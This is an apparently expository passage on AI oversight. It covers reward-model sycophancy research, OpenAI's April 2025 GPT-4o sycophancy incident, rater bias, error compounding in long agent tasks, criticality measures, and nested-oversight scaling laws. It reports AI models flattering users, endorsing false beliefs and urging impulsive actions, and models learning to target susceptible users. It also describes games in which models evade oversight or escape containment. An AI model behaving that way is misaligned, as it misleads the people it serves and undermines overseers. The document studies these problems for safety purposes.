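To see how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer. In others, the user replied to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored all 128 with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

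On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The corrective answers scored higher on most prompts, so optimization should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

The best-of-N test supported this prediction. Selecting from more candidates made the chosen answer agree with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. This result was partly built in, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But the gap was measured on answers one model was instructed to write, and it still predicted selection among another model's ordinary answers. After reinforcement learning, the second model also agreed with users more often.

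The instructions may have changed more than whether the answers agreed with the user. Answers written to support the user could also be warmer or more assertive, and a reward model might score them higher for those qualities. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment.

The similarity between their reward models may not extend to others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models switched from the right answer to a wrong one after the user suggested it. On one set of questions, the rate was 58.4% for a small model based on DeBERTa and 11.7% for Skywork-Llama-8B. Attempts to remove the bias from inside the models cut one model's rate from 36.5% to 16.0% on one test, but raised another's from 75.6% to 88.7% on multiple-choice mathematics.

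### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. They prove that the resulting model is the closest possible to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model.

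In the 55% example, the right penalty is 0.20. Training amplifies errors in the penalty just as it amplifies errors in the reward. At a strength of 10, a penalty of 0.15 leaves agreement at 29% instead of 20%, and a penalty of 0.25 lowers it to 13%. The developer also needs a way to detect when a user holds a false belief and when an answer endorses it, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

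Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar signal. The Shapira team's theory assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the exact optimum, so its percentages show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *The New York Times*, 2025) reports that when someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the chatbot answered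 that it "has potential".

OpenAI usually develops several changes to a model separately and then combines them. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

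OpenAI has not published the weights of these signals, but an invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can combine this way. Suppose the main reward scores answers that agree with a user's false belief 0.10 lower than answers that correct it, and each of three changes raises the score of agreeing answers by 0.04. The starting model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, and the strength of optimization is 50. Training with none of the changes reduces agreement to 0.2%. With any one change, agreement is 1.2% after training, and with any two it is 8%. With all three, agreeing answers score 0.02 higher than correcting ones, and agreement rises to 40%. A developer who tested each change separately would see each one increase agreement by only one percentage point.

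The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI's account is firm about what the company did but tentative about why the model changed.

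| Claim | How OpenAI presented it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | As fact |
| No test that OpenAI ran before launches tracked sycophancy | As fact |
| Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off | As fact |
| Several changes combined to cause the problem | An early assessment that they "may have" |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal | What "we believe" |
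| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | True in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI could have tested the causal claims by retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, or with each change removed in turn, but it reported no such experiment. Its earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was less cautious and said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported that OpenAI's teams had reached a similar conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

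Other research makes the diagnosis plausible, because it suggests that a thumbs-up can accurately measure what people like and still be a poor guide to what helps them. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated the AI's answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would return. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model on "Love" reactions to a chatbot. Across ten past updates, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with how often users reacted this way. But the paper warned that, used alone, such a signal would give too much weight to a positive tone.

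Shapira and colleagues also suspect that raters prefer agreement most strongly when they wrote the prompt themselves, since anyone who holds a false belief will tend to favor answers that agree with it. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own prompts, so their thumbs-up ratings might be especially biased. Nobody has yet tested this conjecture with otherwise identical groups of raters.

### The decision to launch

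Before the launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results. But some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, felt that something was wrong. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees called the version HH, and that users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. They also report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate the user and to keep the conversation going, and created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Both accounts can be true if the discussion happened outside the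 formal review, but they give different impressions of how specific the warning was.

The good results were weak evidence against sycophancy. The automated tests didn't measure it, so a sycophantic model could do as well on them as an honest one. The A/B test was misleading on this point because it measured the same kind of approval that had helped train the model.

As with the staff surveys on capability, the outcome depended on how much weight OpenAI gave to a few people's impressions. Suppose releasing a badly sycophantic model does nine times as much harm as delaying a good update. The formula $p^*=b/(b+L)$ then gives a threshold of 10%, so OpenAI should have waited if the testers' unease implied even a 15% chance of a serious problem. Good results on tests that didn't measure sycophancy were no reason to lower that estimate. OpenAI could also have measured sycophancy directly before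 deciding, since Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would consider blocking a launch over problems such as deception, hallucination or personality flaws, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

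The version that OpenAI restored was itself sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as a March update called GG, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing each version only with the one before it allows sycophancy to build up in small steps. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose has the same weakness, since it only stops a model from becoming more sycophantic than it was when training began.

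### How biased raters are

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer in three sets of human comparisons. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user, on a scale from 0 to 6. In HH-RLHF, a data set from Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The rest were ties. The figures were 28.4% and 19.8% for Chatbot Arena, and 15.8% and 14.3% for Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. Leaving out ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two data sets and 52% in the third.

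These shares are close to the 55% in the worked example, but they include cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The preference for agreement was often strongest in those cases. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but was 2.3 points below it in Community Alignment. The bias therefore depends on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to do, so data from one group of raters may not predict the bias in another.

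Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback based on explicit rules or AI judges could avoid human bias, but AI judges can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for desirable qualities such as supportiveness. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid correcting users who are factually wrong. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 20 such sets of rules, and with 20 sets that rewarded the opposite qualities. Training with the original rules produced more inappropriate agreement than training with the opposite rules, by 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps and 2.95 points after 1,000 (39.9% against 36.9%). The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and the results for 20 random ones went in both directions.

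They also found support for OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested. The increase averaged 7 points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Models trained on user feedback may learn to exploit such information. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduced an earlier finding that models trained this way learn to target susceptible users when they can recognize them.

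### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute that raters are the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, they tested three open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed afterwards. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

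This finding is consistent with the covariance result, which describes the change that training on a reward causes, and that change can be a decrease. The finding also suggests that correcting raters' bias would leave much of the problem in place. However, the models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and part of their earlier training data came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so they could have acquired some of the raters' bias that way.

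The answer also depends on the kind of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. A claim in the prompt influenced even models trained only to predict text, and it influenced them more when it came from a professor than from an unreliable person. But these models mostly kept their answers when a user merely objected, while every version with further training gave up correct answers more often. When the objection named another option, most of the further-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones.

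### Raters whose judgment changes with their state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that the raters' bias, treated as fixed so far, may also vary with working conditions. They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain, for example after reading distressing material, come to favor answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

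If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises their preference for such answers by $\delta$, the overall preference rises by $f\delta$. When $f$ is 20% and $\delta$ is 15 points, a preference of 50% becomes 53%. The reward difference rises by 0.12, and training at a strength of 10 multiplies the odds of the favored answer by 3.3.

A 3-point shift would be hard to notice. If 1,000 raters judge one comparison each, independently, the standard error of the result is 1.6 points. But raters often work in large groups with the same employer, schedule and material, so their judgments can be correlated. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 7.2 points. The shift is still 3 points, less than half the standard error, so anyone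 checking the data could easily miss it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data yet that show such a shift. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate or label harmful content, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers. The paper sets out five predictions instead:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing material.
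- The effect on models is strongest for prompts about trauma and loneliness, and weakest for neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models offer much more validation, relative to practical help, when a user is in distress.
- On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards emotional support over a standard refusal.

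The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline safety cases. A researcher collects at least five answers per prompt from each model and measures features such as how early validation appears and how often answers move on to practical help. A planned pilot would compare three stages of Tülu 3, an open model.

The pilot can show whether these measurements are reliable, but not whether strained raters caused any difference it finds. GPT-4o, not human raters, supplied the preference ratings for Tülu 3's newly generated comparisons. A developer could also produce some of the predicted patterns by deliberately making a model warmer. Testing the first prediction requires records of who rated what, when, and after seeing which material, which are usually private. A developer that has them could check whether raters' preferences drift during a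 shift or after a run of distressing prompts, while holding the topic, model version and rating instructions constant.

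## Long sequences in which one early judgment matters

An AI agent that works for hours makes hundreds of decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next. If a reviewer approves a slightly wrong database design in the first hour, the agent may build on it for the rest of the day. How much this matters depends on whether later steps enlarge the error, leave it unchanged or correct it.

Mathematicians measure the growth of small differences with the *Lyapunov exponent*, written $\lambda$ (unrelated to the earlier uses of that letter). Run a system twice from almost the same starting point, with a tiny difference $\delta$ between the two. After $t$ steps, the difference is roughly

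$$\delta\, e^{\lambda t}$$

for as long as it stays small. It grows if $\lambda$ is positive and shrinks if $\lambda$ is negative. A system is *chaotic* if it follows fixed rules, stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating pattern, but has a positive $\lambda$. In 1963 Edward Lorenz found this sensitivity in a simple model of air currents. As *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out, it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, however accurate the initial data are.

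The *logistic map* is a one-line example. Start with a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with $rx(1-x)$, where $r$ is a constant. For $r = 4$, the growth of an error is easy to work out. Write $x$ as $\sin^2\theta$. Then

$$4x(1-x) = 4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta = \sin^2(2\theta),$$

so each step doubles the angle $\theta$, along with any error in it. The error in $x$ itself grows faster in some steps than in others, but on average it also doubles, which makes $\lambda$ equal to $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million. If you know the starting value to within one part in a million, you can therefore say almost nothing about $x$ after about 20 steps. Measuring it a thousand times more accurately gains you only ten more steps.

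### When a small change in behavior has no predictable effect

Developers who train an agent by reinforcement learning adjust its policy in small steps, choosing each one by estimating how it would change the total reward. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) shows when such an estimate is impossible.

Their condition compares two rates. After a small change to the policy, the agent's path separates from its old path at the rate $\lambda$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, a reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, which shrinks at the rate $-\log\gamma$. If $\lambda$ is smaller than $-\log\gamma$, the weights shrink faster than the paths separate, and the effect on the total reward is at most proportional to the size of the policy change.

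If $\lambda$ is larger than $-\log\gamma$, the paths separate completely while the rewards still matter. For a change of size $\delta$, this takes about $\log(1/\delta)/\lambda$ steps. The weight of rewards at that point is

$$\gamma^{\log(1/\delta)/\lambda} = \delta^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\log\gamma}{\lambda} < 1,$$

so the effect of the change can be as large as $\delta^\alpha$, which for small $\delta$ is much larger than $\delta$. The table shows roughly how much of the total reward is at stake when differences double at every step, as in the logistic map.

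| Discount factor γ | −log γ | Change of one in a million | Change of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.0003% | 0.0000003% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 12% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 82% | 74% |

In the last row, making the change a thousand times smaller hardly reduces its effect. A graph of total reward against the policy's settings would look jagged at every magnification, which is why Wang and colleagues call it fractal. Such a curve has no slope for a training method to estimate and follow. Averaging over more trials doesn't help, because it removes only measurement noise and the curve itself is jagged. A single update to the policy can therefore substantially change the total reward, as *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

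The theorem limits how rough the curve can be, but it doesn't prove that every chaotic system has a curve that rough. For example, if all outcomes earn the same reward, the curve is flat however chaotic the system is.

To test for roughness, Wang and colleagues made many small random changes to a policy and measured how much the results varied. For a smooth curve, doubling the typical size of the changes quadruples the variance, which gives a slope of 2 on a logarithmic plot. The slope was 1.98 for an inverted pendulum, a standard balancing task that isn't chaotic. For the acrobot, a two-part swinging arm known for its chaotic motion, they estimated $\alpha$ at 0.43, which means that a change a million times smaller has an effect only about 390 times smaller. The curve for a simulated hopping robot was nearly straight with a discount factor of 0.8 but had no visible slope at 0.99, the most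 common setting.

These are simulated machines whose positions and speeds vary continuously. Most tasks that people oversee are not like this, and they end after a finite number of steps. Wang and colleagues note that a slope always exists when the number of steps is fixed and the dynamics are smooth. It may still be too steep to be useful, since a small difference that doubles twenty times gives a slope of about a million.

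Language models can also be sensitive to tiny changes. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly altered the numbers that represent a prompt inside a model, then let the model write without randomness. The resulting texts diverged in sudden jumps, so a single growth rate describes the divergence poorly. Different texts can still lead to the same outcome, as when two runs of a coding agent fix the same bug in different ways.

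### Copying an expert

Errors can also grow without chaos. A system that learns by copying an expert sees only the situations the expert gets into. Its first mistake may put it in a situation that none of its examples cover, where it is likely to make another. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell bounded the resulting loss, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. If the system errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the expert's situations, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then its total loss over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

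The square appears because an early mistake can spoil every later step. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is about $\varepsilon$, and a mistake with $k$ steps left can cost up to $k$. Adding these up gives

$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) \approx \frac{T^2\varepsilon}{2}.$$

In a 100-step task with an error rate of 0.1% per step, isolated mistakes would spoil an average of 0.1 steps per run. If the first mistake also spoils every later step, the average is 4.9 steps. In a 1,000-step task, the averages are 1 and 368.

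Ross and colleagues' remedy is *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation. The system first learns from the expert's own runs. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reached. The developer adds these corrections to the data, retrains the system and repeats the process. The extra cost is then about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the system itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 5, the extra cost of the 100-step task falls from 4.9 to 0.5. If mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

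In a kart-racing game, a system that only copied a human driver kept falling off the track, and more laps of data didn't help because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of correction. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a system that copied it never saw how to get past one from close up and often got stuck. These results suggest correcting AI agents when they get into trouble during training, as well as demonstrating good work.

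Quadratic growth is a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that copying alone can do much better with the *logarithmic loss*, the training objective that language models commonly use. Training with this loss limits the chance that the system departs from the expert anywhere in a run, and the performance gap between them then grows only in proportion to $T$. This result requires that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the system uses the same parameters at every step, and that it can copy the expert exactly. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance relative to the expert did not get worse as the runs got longer.

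### Long tasks for AI agents

The simplest model of an agent on a long task assumes that it gets each step right with probability $p$ and never recovers from a mistake. It then completes $H$ steps with probability $p^H$. As *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) sets out, the longest task it can complete with probability $s$ has

$$H = \frac{\log s}{\log p}$$

steps. An agent that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate has an even chance of completing 693. Someone who overestimates an agent's step accuracy by less than one percentage point could therefore trust it with tasks ten times too long.

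In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord applied the same idea to the time a task takes a person. The data then available fitted a constant risk of failure per minute of human work. At that rate, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and reach 80% only on tasks of about 20 minutes. In 2026 Ord abandoned this view because later analyses suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on, which would make failure most likely in the early steps.

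*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure in each minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. At the start, the average risk is 5.5% per minute. After 30 minutes, nearly all the runs that haven't failed are on easy tasks, so the average risk is 1.5%, even though the risk on each task hasn't changed.

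In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao gave an agent the same task at two lengths and compared the opening steps that both versions shared. Each time, asking for twice as many steps lowered the average accuracy on those shared steps. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest single cause. Good results on short tasks are therefore weak evidence that an agent will handle the same opening steps in a long one.

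*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured how success falls with task length for nine AI models on four artificial tasks. The simple model of this decline fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 cases. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% of the time with sixteen. Agents rarely recovered after an error, and average accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Much of that fall may come from the lasting effects of early errors rather than from later steps being harder. The AI models were also several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

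The number of steps an agent can handle in one kind of work is a poor guide to how many it can handle in another. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that agents acting in physical environments may break down after a few steps, while web agents hold up at similar lengths. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats the independence of errors as a useful baseline assumption rather than an established law. It finds that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

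Repeating a task won't catch every error. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, point out that a wrong early choice can influence every later action, and that several runs can reach the same wrong result. If the agent misreads an ambiguous instruction the same way every time, more runs won't reveal the error.

### Which steps need a human

Nobody can check every step of every run, so a reviewer needs to know which steps matter. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposed a measure of this called *criticality*, and *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022) developed it further. Criticality is how much the expected reward varies between the actions available in a situation, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the video game Pong, it is close to 0 while the ball is moving away from the agent's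 paddle and rises as the ball approaches. Spielberg and Azaria used the measure to speed up learning. On a simple route-finding task, their agent found the best route after about 1,000 attempts, compared with 6,000 for a standard method.

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to oversight. They define the *true criticality* of a moment as the reward that an agent would lose, on average, if it took $n$ random actions in a row from that moment and then went back to its policy:

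$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R].$$

Here $R$ is the total discounted reward from time $t$ onwards, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the same policy with the $n$ random actions inserted. To estimate it, the researchers save the game at time $t$, let the agent play on normally, then reload the game many times and play on with random actions.

Measuring true criticality is too slow to do during a live run, so Grushin and colleagues also used a faster proxy, the gap between the agent's scores for its best and worst available actions. A large gap means that the choice is important by the agent's own estimates. They used 1,000 sampled moments to work out how large the true criticality tends to be for each value of the proxy. They then converted the proxy into a *safety margin*, which is a flip distance counted in actions. It is the number of random actions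 the agent can take before the expected loss exceeds a chosen tolerance, with about 95% confidence.

They tested two agents on 100 games each of Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. The table uses a tolerance of one unit of reward.

| Agent's training method | Average safety margin | Margin one step before the agent's destruction | Destructions preceded by a proxy value in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
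| A3C | 9.2 actions | 2.5 actions | 47% |
| APE-X | 4.7 actions | 2.0 actions | 22% |

A person who watched a random 5% of moments would see about 5% of the fatal ones, so the proxy did about nine times better for one agent and four times better for the other. But Grushin and colleagues measured whether the proxy was high just before a loss, and one step before destruction may be too late to intervene. They ran no study with human overseers and did not measure whether a person could have prevented the loss.

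The measure has other problems outside games. A company can't save and reload the world, although it can sometimes rerun an agent in a copy of its systems. Random actions make little sense for an agent that writes text and commands, because most random strings do nothing. Even if they are drawn from a list of valid commands, averaging can hide a disaster. If one of a thousand possible commands would delete a database and do 1,000 units of harm, and the others are harmless, a random command does 1 unit of harm on average. Spielberg and Azaria describe a similar case, a driver on an empty straight road, where most actions are harmless but a sharp turn into a wall is not.

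True criticality can also be low when help is most needed. If an agent is about to destroy itself, random actions can hardly make things worse. In Beamrider the proxy often stayed high at such moments, probably because the agent had learned from similar situations that the choice mattered. The proxy would not stay high for an agent that had never learned to recognize the danger.

An action may also start to look dangerous only long after the mistake that caused it. Suppose an agent is deleting the records of former customers. At step 4 it misreads a date and puts current customers on the deletion list, and at step 60 it asks permission to delete every record on the list. A reviewer who sees only the request at step 60 has little reason to refuse. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, observes that an agent usually carries out a harmful action at a later step than the one where it decided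 on it. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the *decisive failure step* as the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success, which in this example is step 4.

To find such steps, Shah changes one step of a recorded run, lets the agent continue from there several times and measures how often the outcome changes. Asking an AI model to read the record and identify the step that caused the failure works much worse, with about 14% accuracy on a standard test. Both methods are used after a failure has happened. For live oversight, *From Control to Foresight* (2026) argues that people approve steps without seeing how their approval affects later events, and proposes using simulation to show them these effects.

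### Chains of overseers

Overseers can also form a chain. In *nested oversight*, a trusted AI model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every link must succeed, so the whole chain's chance of success is the product of each link's chance.

To estimate realistic figures, the researchers had language models play four games in which one side tries to evade the other's oversight. They then calculated how often a chain would succeed if the final system were 400 points above the first overseer on the Elo scale, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead gives a player about a 91% chance of winning. The success rates were 51.7% for judging debates, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for containing an AI in a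 simulated escape attempt. The debate figure is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

A longer chain can be better, because each extra link narrows the gap between an overseer and the system it checks. In some of the games, this outweighed the extra chance of failure. The estimates assume that the links are independent. The chain does better than the product of the links' success rates if overseers tend to succeed or fail together, and worse if an undetected flaw in one model makes the next check harder. Engels and colleagues tested only single links, with models instructed to play a role, so the percentages are rough guides at best.

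### Errors that die out and errors that people can undo

Many systems correct small errors on their own. A driver who drifts to the left steers back, and a programmer whose tests fail fixes the code. If each step keeps a share $a$ of the existing error and adds a new error of at most $\varepsilon$, the total never exceeds

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-a},$$

however long the task. With $a = 0.9$, the limit is ten times the error of one step. In such a system, an early misjudgment soon stops mattering.

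In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a simple controller trained to copy an expert can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances fade quickly if left alone. The errors grow because the controller's own corrections push the system off course. In one simulation, doing nothing led to larger errors than the trained controllers at first, but smaller errors than any of them by the end. More complex controllers did better, including ones that committed to several actions at a time. For discrete choices, such as words or chess moves, errors grow at most polynomially.

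When errors don't fade, a checkpoint can stop them from spreading. In the earlier example with 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the first mistake spoiled everything after it, and the agent lost an average of 4.9 steps. If a reviewer checks the work after every ten steps and puts the agent back on course, the average falls to about 0.55. If each check independently misses 20% of failures, the average is about 0.8. But if the reviewer always overlooks the mistake, the average stays at 4.9.

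Checking very small steps can make extremely long tasks possible. An agent that never recovered from a mistake would need an error rate below one in a million to have an even chance of completing a million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a task of that length by splitting it into the smallest possible pieces. The system also treated badly formatted answers as a warning that the reasoning behind them might be wrong. This approach is better suited to tasks whose steps are known in advance than to open-ended work, where deciding on the steps is itself an early judgment.

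When a check finds a mistake, somebody still has to undo its effects. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that most current agents have limited ability to detect and reverse an error late in a long run. The method in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) returns the agent to a checkpoint from before the mistake but lets it remember what it learned. This raised average success on long tasks by up to 6.57 percentage points.

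A rollback can restore files and databases, but it may not be able to reverse a payment or recall an email. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that rollback was the rarest capability among the long-running agents it covered, and that the ability to undo effects outside the agent's own system was even rarer. A human check is therefore most valuable just before an irreversible action, provided the reviewer can see the earlier decisions that led to it.

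## Estimating sensitivity before deployment

A reviewer who must approve or block an irreversible action can work out beforehand how easily an error in judgment would change the decision. This requires a rule that turns judgments into a decision and a measure of how much such judgments vary.

Take an AI agent that asks to install a software update on a company's servers. The update does harm only if it contains a fault, the tests miss the fault, and the fault damages customer data before anyone can undo the update. The reviewer puts the chance of a fault at 20%, the chance that the tests then miss it at 30%, and the chance that it then damages data at 15%. The risk of harm is

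$$p = 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.15 = 0.009 = 0.9\%.$$

With the payoffs of the opening example, approving is worth $1-100p$ and the threshold is 1%, so the reviewer approves.

### The procedure

The same steps work for any oversight task:

1. Write the decision as a function of the human judgments behind it. Here the function multiplies three probabilities and compares the result with 1%.
2. Measure how much people's judgments vary when they judge the same thing.
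3. Change all the judgments at once by random errors of that size, work out the decision again, and repeat this thousands of times.
4. Count how often the decision flips.
5. Weight each flip by what the wrong decision would cost.

For a leaderboard, the judgments are votes, and dropping the most influential votes is a worst-case version of step 3. For an agent's run, a similar test on actions measures their criticality.

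It helps to find the flip distance before simulating anything. If only one of the three judgments is too low, the true value has to be 11% higher than the judged one to push the risk to 1%, but if all three are too low, 3.6% each is enough. Few people could tell a 20% chance of a fault from a 21% chance, yet if all three true values are 5% higher than judged, at 21%, 31.5% and 15.75%, the risk is 1.04% and the reviewer should have blocked the update.

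Real errors differ in size and direction. Suppose each judgment has an independent *log-normal* error of 0.3. This means that the logarithm of the true value divided by the judged value follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. About two thirds of the time, the true value is then between 0.74 and 1.35 times the judged one. Multiplying the judgments adds their logarithms, so the error in the risk has a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.52. In an example this simple, a formula can replace the simulation:

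$$P(p > 1\%) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log(1/0.9)}{0.52}\right) \approx 42\%,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. The decision flips 42% of the time.

The median risk is still 0.9%, but the mean is 1.03%, because doubling the risk adds twice as much as halving it removes. The expected payoff depends on the mean, so approving is worth −0.03 on average. The reviewer who treated 0.9% as exact expected a gain of 0.10. Allowing for error therefore makes blocking the better choice, though only slightly.

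The flips do more harm than that small difference suggests. When the risk is above 1%, approving loses 0.53 on average. When it is below 1%, blocking gives up an average gain of 0.33. Compared with someone who knew the true risk, a reviewer who approves loses 0.22 on average and one who blocks loses 0.19. Neither option is clearly better, but the reviewer could gain a good deal by learning more about the risk.

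### How much people's judgments vary

The error of 0.3 was an assumption. To measure the actual error, a developer can ask two people to judge the same items independently, take the logarithm of the ratio between their answers, and divide the standard deviation of those logarithms by $\sqrt2$. An error of 0.3 means that in half of all pairs, the larger answer exceeds the smaller by more than a third.

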